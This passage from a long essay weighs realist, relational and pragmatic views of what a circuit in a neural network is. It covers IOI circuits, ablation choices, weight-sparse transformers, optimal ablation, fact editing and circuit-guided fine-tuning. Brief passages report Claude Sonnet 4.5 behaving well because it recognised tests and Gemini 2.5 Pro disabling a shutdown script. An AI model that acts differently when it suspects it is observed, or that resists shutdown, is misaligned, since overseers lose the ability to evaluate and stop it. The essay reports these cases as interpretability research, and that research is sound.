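Replacement with similar amino acids gave the smallest circuits at the 85% faithfulness threshold, and the circuits from the other corruptions contained most of the same components. Circuits found with one corruption also kept comparable scores when tested with another. Shuffling recovered 83% of the individual neurons found with similar amino acids. Chance can't explain that overlap, because the neurons of interest were under 2% of the model's total. Pomerants and colleagues concluded that the corruption affects how compact the circuit is more than which mechanism it reveals.

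This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular corruption. But the four methods were not very independent, because they all used the same discovery algorithm, metric and type of ablation, and all damaged the copy from which the model retrieves its answer. Someone who thinks that a circuit depends on the evaluation setup would also expect similar results here, because the setups are nearly the same. Pomerants and colleagues also limited their analysis to heads and neurons selected consistently across repeated runs, which probably favours stable results.

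Realists who treat agreement between methods as evidence for their view also have to weigh cases where methods disagree. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks. Some of what looks like a shared core may be components that the model needs for almost every task.

### One test on six models

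Another approach is to keep the test and change only the model. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for IOI in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, using OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five Stanford models of the same architecture. The Stanford models were trained the same way except for the random seed, which sets things like the initial weights. All six choose the right name on at least 98.9% of prompts.

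He and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" calls for "Mary", and changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John". They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last position with the same heads' outputs from the other prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold.

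The test involved very little searching. For each model, He and colleagues took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tried all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tried each of the model's 144 heads alone and in every possible pair.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
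| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the others need two, but GPT-2 small differs from the others in more than its seed. The seed makes a difference at 95%, where three of the Stanford models need two heads and two need three. (The figure of four for GPT-2 small covers only its 14 candidate heads.)

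With the prompts, swap, metric and units all fixed, only the weights can explain why the results differ. The test also gave a definite answer for each model, since at 90% no other candidate set of the same size passed. The three heads it picked in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by other means. Similar differences appear outside language models. He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks to tell whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but at 90%, ten needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

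The score does depend on the model, but the model is only one of the five things that determine it. A change in score between models therefore doesn't show that circuit size is a property of the model alone. Seeds 21 and 49 have the same circuit size at 90% but different sizes at 95%. In one of the Stanford models, the size at 95% went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy barely changed.

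The success rates support the realist better than the head counts do. The best pair succeeds 96.3% of the time for seed 21 and 90.7% for seed 49, whatever the threshold. But these rates apply only to swapping heads at the last position. Two or three heads are enough to change the answer there, while Wang and colleagues needed 26 to describe the whole route from the names to the output.

### Models trained to have separable circuits

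These disputes are hard to settle in ordinary networks because a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to train models without this problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small transformers, trained on Python code, in which nearly every weight is zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer as training goes on, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others.

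One of the 20 test tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the 9 in the circuit are a sizeable share of them. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicts text equally well.

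A second circuit, which closes nested lists, is supported by better evidence than its size. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so the OpenAI researchers reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did make those mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. A circuit that merely happened to score well would be unlikely to lead to a correct prediction like this. In a summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao, who led the project, described the circuits as global rather than dependent on particular inputs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* goes further, testing whether researchers can understand single weights over the whole training distribution instead of one task at a time.

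The most serious criticism came in February 2026 in a LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Its author trained similar models and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. The author then applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so pruning had presumably assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

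In another experiment, the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first of two names, and the prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. Many of the resulting circuits worked on such pairs but failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those prompts right. Circuits that output the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name would show the same pattern.

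The author blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The experiments used zero ablation, and the author suspects that mean ablation, which OpenAI used, might have given larger but more faithful circuits. A realist can welcome this criticism, because calling a circuit unfaithful implies that the model has something for it to match. But a small circuit with a good score may not be the one the model uses, and the OpenAI researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which it must be possible to set the irrelevant parts to any value they take in ordinary text without affecting the result.

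Dense models may not contain circuits like these. The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These results suggest that the dense model has a similar signal, but the researchers trained the two models to correspond, which explains some of the match. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, so a frontier version is unlikely.

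Evidence from dense models is more useful here. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse-autoencoder features, so dense models may be less tangled than many researchers had assumed. But the circuit they found for subject–verb agreement has many more neurons than the string-closing circuit, which has two.

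## The view that a circuit belongs to the model and the question together

On the relational view, a complete claim about a circuit names the model and the evaluation setup as well as the components. "These 26 heads are the IOI circuit" is incomplete in the same way as "Leeds is to the north", since Leeds is north of London but south of Edinburgh. Realists need a definition of a circuit that doesn't mention a test, and if the relational view is right, no such definition exists.

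The main argument has three premises:

1. The circuit for a task is the smallest part of the network that preserves the behaviour when researchers remove everything else.
2. Removing a component from a running network means replacing its activation, so "remove" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the replacement values.
3. Different replacement values give different smallest circuits.

It follows that no subgraph is the circuit for a task apart from a setup.

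The first premise is the working definition behind most faithfulness scores. The second reflects how networks run. Later components need a number from every earlier one, so removing a component means replacing its output with some value, and zero is one choice of value. The third is an empirical claim, and the toy model of "is" and "are" is an example of it, because k is in the smallest perfect circuit under zero ablation but not under mean or resample ablation.

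The argument also needs the unlisted assumption that no replacement value is the correct one. If one were, the others would be bad tests.

### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues tested the third premise on models whose algorithms they knew completely. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer without training. One such program, X-Proportion, reads a string and outputs the proportion of "x" characters so far at each position. For "xabx" it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

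The compiled model has two layers, but it uses only the MLP block in the first and the attention head in the second. The MLP block marks which characters are "x", and the head averages those marks over the characters so far. The head also has a direct connection from the input, but it uses that connection only to get each character's position, which it needs to average over the right characters.

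Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Resample ablation replaces the connection's activation with the one it has on another string. The third character of any string is in third place, so the position information stays the same, the head works as before, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the connection has to be included, because without that information the head can't distinguish which characters come earlier and the output is wrong.

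Conmy and colleagues had used this model in 2023 to grade three automated discovery methods. Their answer key included the connection, as zero ablation requires, but all three methods searched with resample ablation or an approximation to it, and none fully matched the key. Miller and colleagues then graded connection-level versions of the methods against the circuit that resample ablation requires. All three perfectly recovered both this circuit and the one for a second compiled program, which reverses a string.

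The conflict between circuits here is hard to blame on measurement error, because the researchers knew the program and the exact effect of each ablation and still had two candidates. According to Miller and colleagues, the remaining question is whether working out the positions is part of the task. The model is tiny, so the result shows that the third premise can hold but not how often it does. The same thing seems to happen in a trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, where Yavuz found neurons that mattered when zeroed but hardly at all when resampled.

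Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IOI. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever determines that a name comes next. For those who take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name, they recommend mean ablation. The replacement value is then part of the question, because it determines what information the components outside the circuit still provide after ablation.

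The IOI score also changed with the number of prompts behind each average, and with whether the averaging came before or after the division. These look like ordinary measurement choices, since averaging over more prompts doesn't give the model a different task. The relational view therefore explains only some of the variation in scores.

Some findings fit either view. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on IOI in which each combination of corruption method and metric recovered a different part of the published circuit, and none recovered all of it. A realist would see these as partial views of one object, while a relationalist would reply that the published circuit used as the standard also came from a particular setup.

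### Queries, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts the relational idea in a general form. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.) It defines an interpretability task by three things:

- a distribution of queries, which are questions about what the network does or would do, such as "what would the output be if this head's activation were zero?"
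- a class of admissible explanations, such as all subgraphs made of heads and MLP blocks
- an error measure, which compares an explanation's answer to a query with the network's own

The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

risk(e) = average over queries q of error(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. Circuit faithfulness is a special case in which the explanations are subgraphs and the queries are about the output when everything outside the subgraph is ablated. Interchange intervention accuracy is another special case, and equals one minus the risk when the queries are equally likely swaps and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1.

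A small example in the paper shows how the best explanation depends on the queries. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Each candidate circuit sets the components outside it to zero.

| Circuit | Output on ordinary inputs | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | right | right | right |
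| A | right | right | wrong when the input is 0 |
| B | right | wrong when the input is 0 | right |
| none | wrong when the input is 1 | wrong | wrong |

If the only query is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs, three circuits tie for best, and the two smallest are A alone and B alone. A second query might ask what happens when a researcher sets A to 1. The real network then outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with only B leaves out A, so it predicts that the output will still follow the input, and it is wrong half the time if both inputs are equally common. A query about B rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so the circuit with both is now the best one, although the network hasn't changed.

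*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that there is no single correct explanation of a neural network. But once a researcher fixes the queries, the candidate explanations and the error measure, finding the best explanation is an objective problem, and the answer is a property of the system and the task together.

### Relative but not subjective

Many quantities in physics are relative without being matters of opinion. Suppose a passenger walks at 5 km/h towards the front of a train travelling at 100 km/h. The passenger's velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and a figure of 20 km/h relative to the train would be wrong. But the question "how fast is the passenger really moving?" has no answer until someone specifies a frame of reference.

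Similarly, the position connection in X-Proportion belongs to the circuit relative to zero ablation but not resample ablation. A researcher who gets either fact wrong is wrong about the model.

The comparison is imperfect because a simple rule, in this case adding 100, converts a velocity from one frame to another. Seth and colleagues' tests showed that no such rule exists for faithfulness scores, so a reader who wants the score under a different ablation has to run the experiment again.

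Observers in different frames also agree on some quantities, such as how fast two passengers are moving relative to each other. The equivalent for circuits would be a set of components that appear in the circuit under every reasonable setup. In the toy model, with the margin as the metric, u and v would qualify but k would not, and a realist might well call u and v the real circuit. But the typical pair of circuits in Mahale's data shared very few edges, so a core common to all of them would be tiny, if there is one at all. Circuits from a narrower range of setups have more in common, as the protein model showed.

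### Hearts, assembly lines and frogs

Philosophers of biology have been arguing about a similar question for decades. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, yet only the pumping seems to be its function. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that this is because we have a particular explanation in mind. Roughly, the definition is:

x functions as an F in system s, relative to an analysis A of what s can do, if x is able to F in s and A adequately explains what s can do partly by appealing to that ability.

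The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste. "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong only because explanations don't usually appeal to the noise. Cummins noted that the phrase wouldn't sound odd if psychologists explained some trait by the heart's steady thump. Similarly, when an assembly line makes several products, a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product but be that worker's function in making another.

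On Cummins's account, a name mover head in GPT-2 small functions as a copier of names relative to an explanation of how the model does IOI. Most realists could accept that much, since the researcher has to pick a task on any view. But Cummins made functions relative to the ability under study and an analysis of it, not to replacement values, so his account supports the relational view of circuits only if choosing a replacement value amounts to choosing which ability to explain. That is plausible when the choice determines whether the question is "which name?" or "a name or something else?", but not when it only changes the number of prompts in an average.

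Craver, in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* (2001), combined Cummins's account with work on mechanisms. In *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), he went further, arguing that functional description always depends on an observer's decision about what matters in a system. According to Craver, causes and effects in the world have no purposes, and mechanisms and functions come into view only when someone picks out a behaviour as worth explaining. Lee and Dewhurst, writing about this position, point out that standard definitions allow a mechanism only as a mechanism for some phenomenon. On the relational view of circuits, the question likewise determines which facts about the weights identify a circuit.

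*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if functions depend on a perspective, so do the levels of a mechanism. It therefore rejects the compromise that questions determine what the parts are for, while the division into parts and levels exists in the system regardless of the question. Applied to circuits, the argument would make the choice between heads and features part of the question too.

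*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about sparse autoencoders, which divide the same activations into more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings. Interpretability researchers often treat this as a defect, but it is a defect only if there is one true division to find. This argument is harder to apply to attention heads, which are part of the architecture whatever question the researcher asks.

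Realists could turn to a rival theory, on which a part's function is whatever effect natural selection favoured it for. A network component's function would then be whatever effect led training to keep it, which would be a fact about the network's history and would not depend on any ablation.

However, Huneman (2013), in *Weak Realism in the Etiological Theory of Functions*, argues that history doesn't determine functions in enough detail. Selection favoured frogs whose eyes helped them catch moving flies, but this doesn't show whether the function is to detect flies or to detect moving things, because the two occurred together. Biologists have several methods for separating such effects, and the methods can disagree. Where they all agree, Huneman finds realism about the function plausible. Many properties in training data also occur together, so a history of training probably wouldn't determine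 functions in enough detail either.

### Parts that work but are not needed

Realists can reply more directly by rejecting the argument's first premise, because they treat preserved behaviour only as evidence that researchers have found the circuit.

Cummins provides a good example for defenders of this view, although he used it to criticise the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who had analysed a part's function in terms of what the system needs in order to work. People normally have two kidneys, and the left one isn't needed as long as the right one works. On Nagel's analysis the left kidney would have no function, yet it removes waste from the blood all the time.

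Similarly, the name movers in GPT-2 small copy the name in the intact model, but backup heads take over if a researcher ablates them. A definition based only on what happens when a part is missing would miss the name movers' role.

I think this reply succeeds against the first premise as stated, but it doesn't refute a broader relational view. A query can be about what is left after ablation, what a component contributes in an ordinary run, or what happens when a researcher sets the component to a particular value, as in the example with A and B. A circuit is then the best answer to a stated set of queries, which someone still has to choose.

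X-Proportion also remains a problem for realists. They can say that the position connection belongs to the circuit because the program reads positions, regardless of the resample ablation result. But if a circuit includes everything the answer depends on, it also includes every constant offset that later components rely on, which in a language model could be a large part of the network. If it includes only what varies with the answer, it excludes the position connection. Realists need a reason, independent of the researcher's question, to prefer one of these standards.

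*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is compatible with the realist view that there is one true algorithm. It points out that a realist still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm, and whether the evidence can do so depends on the queries.

### Is there a correct way to remove a component?

Another way to resist the argument is to defend one replacement value as the correct one. Li and Janson (2024) come closest to this in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They start by asking how well the model could have done on a task without a given component.

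An ablation can damage a model's performance by deleting information the model needs or by inserting false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%. If a researcher inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer. The extra damage comes from the replacement, so it shouldn't count towards the component's importance.

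Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as possible by replacing the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average, over inputs x in D, of loss(model's output on x with the component set to a, full model's output on x)

Li and Janson prove that no replacement does less damage than the best constant, provided that the replacement carries no information about the current input. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is an average of their losses, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from an unrelated prompt all meet the condition, so any damage they do beyond the minimum is spoofing. Li and Janson search for the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

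For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling from a random IOI prompt. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compared better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other ablations, automated search found circuits with fewer edges and losses 84–85% lower. This should encourage realists, since the method with the best theoretical justification also comes closest to agreeing with a detailed study of the mechanism.

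But the formula for a* still contains a loss and a distribution of inputs. Li and Janson measure loss as the distance from the model's own output, and they acknowledge that measuring it against the correct answers could give very different results. For example, a component that adds noise may change the predictions without making them better or worse on average, in which case it matters by the first measure but not by the second.

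The toy model shows how the circuit depends on the inputs. The subject is singular in every scored prompt, so u, v and k always output 2, 2 and 1. Those are the optimal constants, and with them the empty circuit reproduces the model perfectly. If we add an equal number of plural prompts, u and v vary, no constant can replace either, and the smallest perfect circuit consists of u and v.

A researcher also has to decide how many constants to allow. For single components on IOI, Li and Janson mostly used a separate constant for each token position, but for circuits they used one constant for all positions after the first token. In the X-Proportion case, that choice would decide whether the connection can be removed. It can be if each position has its own constant, because the constants can carry the position information, but a single constant loses that information, so the connection has to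 stay.

Optimal ablation therefore removes one free choice, the replacement value, once a researcher has made the others. Li and Janson say there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is right. They also warn that optimised constants might bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms waste capacity, but the backup name movers suggest that some models have them anyway.

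### Whether any subgraph can be a circuit

The relational view may make circuits too easy to find, because almost any subgraph might be the best relative to some setup. Suppose we keep 26 random heads in GPT-2 small and replace the activations of all the others with their values on a prompt that says "shop" instead of "store". This changes very little, so the random heads should score close to 100% on the plain ratio. A researcher could also limit the allowed explanations to a short list on which the favoured circuit is the only decent candidate.

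Some of these tricks are easy to catch. In the "shop" example, the empty circuit also scores close to 100%, so the smallest circuit that scores well contains nothing. The normalised formula also fails visibly, because its denominator is close to zero.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't stop researchers from choosing a task that makes their preferred explanation win. It requires them to report the choice, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption and not as a finding. The paper also shows that using fewer queries doesn't help to single out one explanation. If at least one explanation answers every query perfectly, dropping queries can add perfect explanations but never remove any. In the example with A and B, dropping the two interventions increased the number of perfect circuits from one to three.

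Disclosing the evaluation setup is useful, but the setup can still be pointless. Cummins faced the same difficulty with the heart. Each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, these sounds combine into a noise, and the heart explains why that noise throbs. All of this is true, and it seems to make throbbing a function of the heart.

Cummins answered that such an analysis has little explanatory interest. An analysis is more interesting when the abilities of the parts are much simpler than the ability it explains, when they are different in kind, and when the way the parts are organised accounts for much of that ability. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three counts. Cummins accepted that this leaves only a difference of degree, and said the result may be "philosophically disappointing".

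By this standard, the account of IOI by Wang and colleagues does well. The heads detect a repeated name, steer attention and copy a token. Each of these steps is simpler than the task, and their order matters. An account of the 26 random heads could contain only the fact that together they keep the score high.

But a made-up story about those heads could have just as many simple steps in just as clever an order. Cummins's definition rules it out by requiring that the analysis adequately explain what the system can do, which a false story doesn't. This restores part of the realist position, because whether a head copies names is a fact about the network, whatever question we ask.

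How a circuit is described also limits which setups are acceptable for testing it. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit described as a set of connections needs a test that ablates connections, and one described at particular token positions needs a test at those positions. They found no similar rule for choosing the replacement value, which requires the researcher to decide what the circuit is supposed to do.

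## The view that a circuit is a working model, judged by its use

To pragmatists, a circuit is a simplified description of a network, and a good one helps people predict what the network will do, change its behaviour or notice when something is going wrong. Similarly, the London Underground map distorts distances and directions, but it is better than an accurate street map for planning a train journey.

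On the relational view, a circuit claim is true or false once someone has stated the question. A pragmatist can accept this and still think the true answer may be of little use. In the toy model that chooses between "is" and "are", the margin for "is" is u + v + k. Under resample ablation, the smallest perfect circuit consists of u and v. Suppose an engineer wants the model to output "are" even after singular subjects. Setting the whole circuit to zero doesn't achieve this, because k still gives "is" a margin of 1. Changing k from 1 to −5 does, since 2 + 2 − 5 = −1. The engineer therefore needs to change a component outside the circuit, even though the circuit claim is true.

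In a philosophical version of the pragmatic view, Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors a unique real structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also treats explanations as models for prediction, manipulation and control, but it keeps the relational idea that a fully stated task has an objectively best answer. Some researchers similarly defend interventions that critics consider illusory by appealing to prediction and control.

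### The case for judging by results

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests, run on current models, that stand in for a longer-term safety goal.

The change came partly from experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and researchers in the field kept reducing their approximation error, but nobody could tell what a lower error allowed people to do. Testing autoencoders on practical tasks was more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. The autoencoders did help researchers find things in models that they hadn't thought to look for. Faithfulness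 scores have a similar problem, since a score of 87% doesn't show what anyone could do with the IOI circuit.

The post's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this awareness, and subtracted it while the model ran. The misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers understood very little of the mechanism, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

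In another case, Google DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied. They never had to look inside the network. A pragmatist therefore expects a circuit to be more useful than methods that take less work, including changing the prompt.

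In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a general standard for interpretability work, which is "actionable" if its findings lead people to make decisions outside interpretability that they wouldn't otherwise have made. They rate work by how concrete the proposed action is and how well anyone has tested it. The IOI study and the ACDC paper rank low on both scales, although they value both as groundwork. They also point out that a finding like "layers 7 and 9 interact" does little to help a developer fix a fault.

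Google DeepMind cares whether a description of a model is true, and so do Orgad and colleagues. In a footnote, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts a successful prediction as evidence that the researchers' understanding is real. Orgad and colleagues include faithfulness among their criteria, and require that intervening on the named components change the target behaviour as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. A stricter pragmatist would say that only usefulness makes a circuit good. The two positions differ only if a description can be true or useful without being both.

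### Where a model stores a fact and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact helps someone change that fact. The test used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly, such as "Autonomous University of Madrid is located in Spain".

To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which restores a signal instead of removing one. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that it could no longer give the right answer. They then copied the MLP outputs from five neighbouring layers of an ordinary run into the noisy run, at one token position, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

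tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(ordinary) − p(noisy))

Here p is the probability of the right answer. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. Causal tracing finds layers rather than circuits, but it uses the same kind of intervention.

Hase and colleagues then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that alters one MLP weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer, such as "Sweden". They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

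rewrite score = (p(false answer) after − p(false answer) before) / (1 − p(false answer) before)

Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was large. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. An editor would do better to always choose an early-to-middle layer than to use the tracing results.

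One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the result also held in experiments with more room for tracing to help. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the editing problem closely resembled causal tracing, because the model had to recover the right answer from a noisy subject.

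Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute, much as changing k overrides u and v in the toy model. They conclude that finding where the model carries the information, as tracing does, is different from finding where an edit would work best. This fits the relational view well, but a realist can also accept it, since the fact may be exactly where tracing locates it. Pragmatists point out that knowing this location didn't help with the edit.

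The result also weakens the common argument that a successful edit confirms a localisation claim. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* argues that assessing a location requires knowing the effect of the best possible intervention there. Even that effect is weak evidence until someone has tried equally good edits elsewhere.

A newer experiment removes the doubt about whether the localisation was correct. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted made-up facts in a model through known sets of parameters and then tried to make the model forget them. Their localisation score identified where each fact had been planted almost perfectly (0.981, where chance is 0.5), but the storage site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Intervening through LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, was better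 for 35 of the 36. As in the GPT-J experiments, making one fixed choice for every fact worked better than choosing by where each fact was stored.

### Circuits as guides to retraining

Other studies have found that localisation helps. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing became less successful when randomly chosen neurons replaced the ones its method had selected. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses circuits to guide LoRA and reports more efficient fine-tuning, mostly on mathematical tasks.

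Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, ran a more demanding comparison. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on tasks such as arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on a set of general questions. In one version they trained every parameter. In another they trained only the 800 components (individual weight matrices) in the task's circuit and froze the rest. In a third they trained 800 components chosen at random, with the same balance of attention and MLP components as the circuit.

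Training only the circuit worked much better than training everything, but no better than training the random components. Chen and colleagues suspect that the benefit came from having fewer parameters to train. They also found that circuits change during fine-tuning, especially their attention components, so training only the old circuit can freeze parts that the retrained model would have used. Training the components of the circuit found after an ordinary fine-tuning run gave clearly better results on arithmetic. This suggests that circuits can help in choosing which parts to fine-tune, although this method requires fine-tuning the model once beforehand to find them.

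Chen and colleagues think localisation looks more useful than it is because researchers usually test it on factual knowledge, which depends mainly on the more stable MLP blocks. To check this, they made models unlearn either hazardous biology knowledge or induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. "Forgetting" in the table is one minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and "retention" is accuracy on the general questions.

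| Components trained | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

As predicted, the circuit's advantage over random components is larger for biology, but it is only about two percentage points, compared with less than one for induction. One task of each kind is not enough to establish a general rule.

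Edits guided by circuits may also have side effects. Li and Subramani warn that changing a circuit's components may disturb other tasks, because circuits for different tasks share so many components. They add that this concern applies less to methods that adjust a direction in the activations, as Anthropic's did. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) also found that 200 circuits for editing different facts in GPT-2 Large overlapped much more than random sets of the same size. It suggests that editors could take advantage of this overlap by reusing circuits instead of finding a new one for every fact. Both could be right, since shared components make circuits easier to find but also make edits more likely to affect other tasks.

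### Objections to judging by use

A tool can work for reasons other than the ones its explanation gives. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, the direction that the researchers subtracted might have contained something related to misalignment as well as awareness of being tested, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises this possibility in a footnote and considers it unlikely. If it were true, the 8% figure would be a poor estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the figure is useful only if the intervention works roughly as the researchers think.

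A pragmatist can reply that this is one more prediction to test, for instance by checking that the same procedure doesn't cause misbehaviour in a model known to behave well. That is reasonable, but it makes the strict version of the view hard to maintain, because a description that has to help in more situations has to get more right about the mechanism.

Like faithfulness, usefulness depends on a setup. Qian and colleagues chose the best parameters to edit under two similar unlearning objectives, and the two selections shared only about 14% of their combined members. Pragmatists' claims about circuits are therefore still relative to a setup, but pragmatists have a better way of choosing between setups. People can argue about whether a goal is worth pursuing, while it is often unclear why anyone should prefer one replacement value to another. The test still has to match the goal. In Google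 DeepMind's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning could do extremely well on a benchmark and miss real strategic deception.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that don't use the model's internals, work will survive by winning that competition rather than by producing understanding. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made the related point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but thinks researchers already do more of it than its value justifies because they enjoy it. Orgad and colleagues likewise don't require every study to have an immediate use.

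*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a benchmark of usefulness can also give a high score to an empty explanation if it lacks a null model or an estimate of uncertainty. Comparing a circuit with prompting or ordinary fine-tuning, as pragmatists recommend, shows whether the circuit is worth the effort, but not whether it matters which components are in it. Testing that requires an uninformative control of the same form, such as a random set of components of the same size. In the arithmetic experiment by Chen and colleagues, the circuit passed the first comparison but failed the second, so without the random components the result would have looked like a success for circuit-guided training.

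## Whether one circuit or many pass the same test

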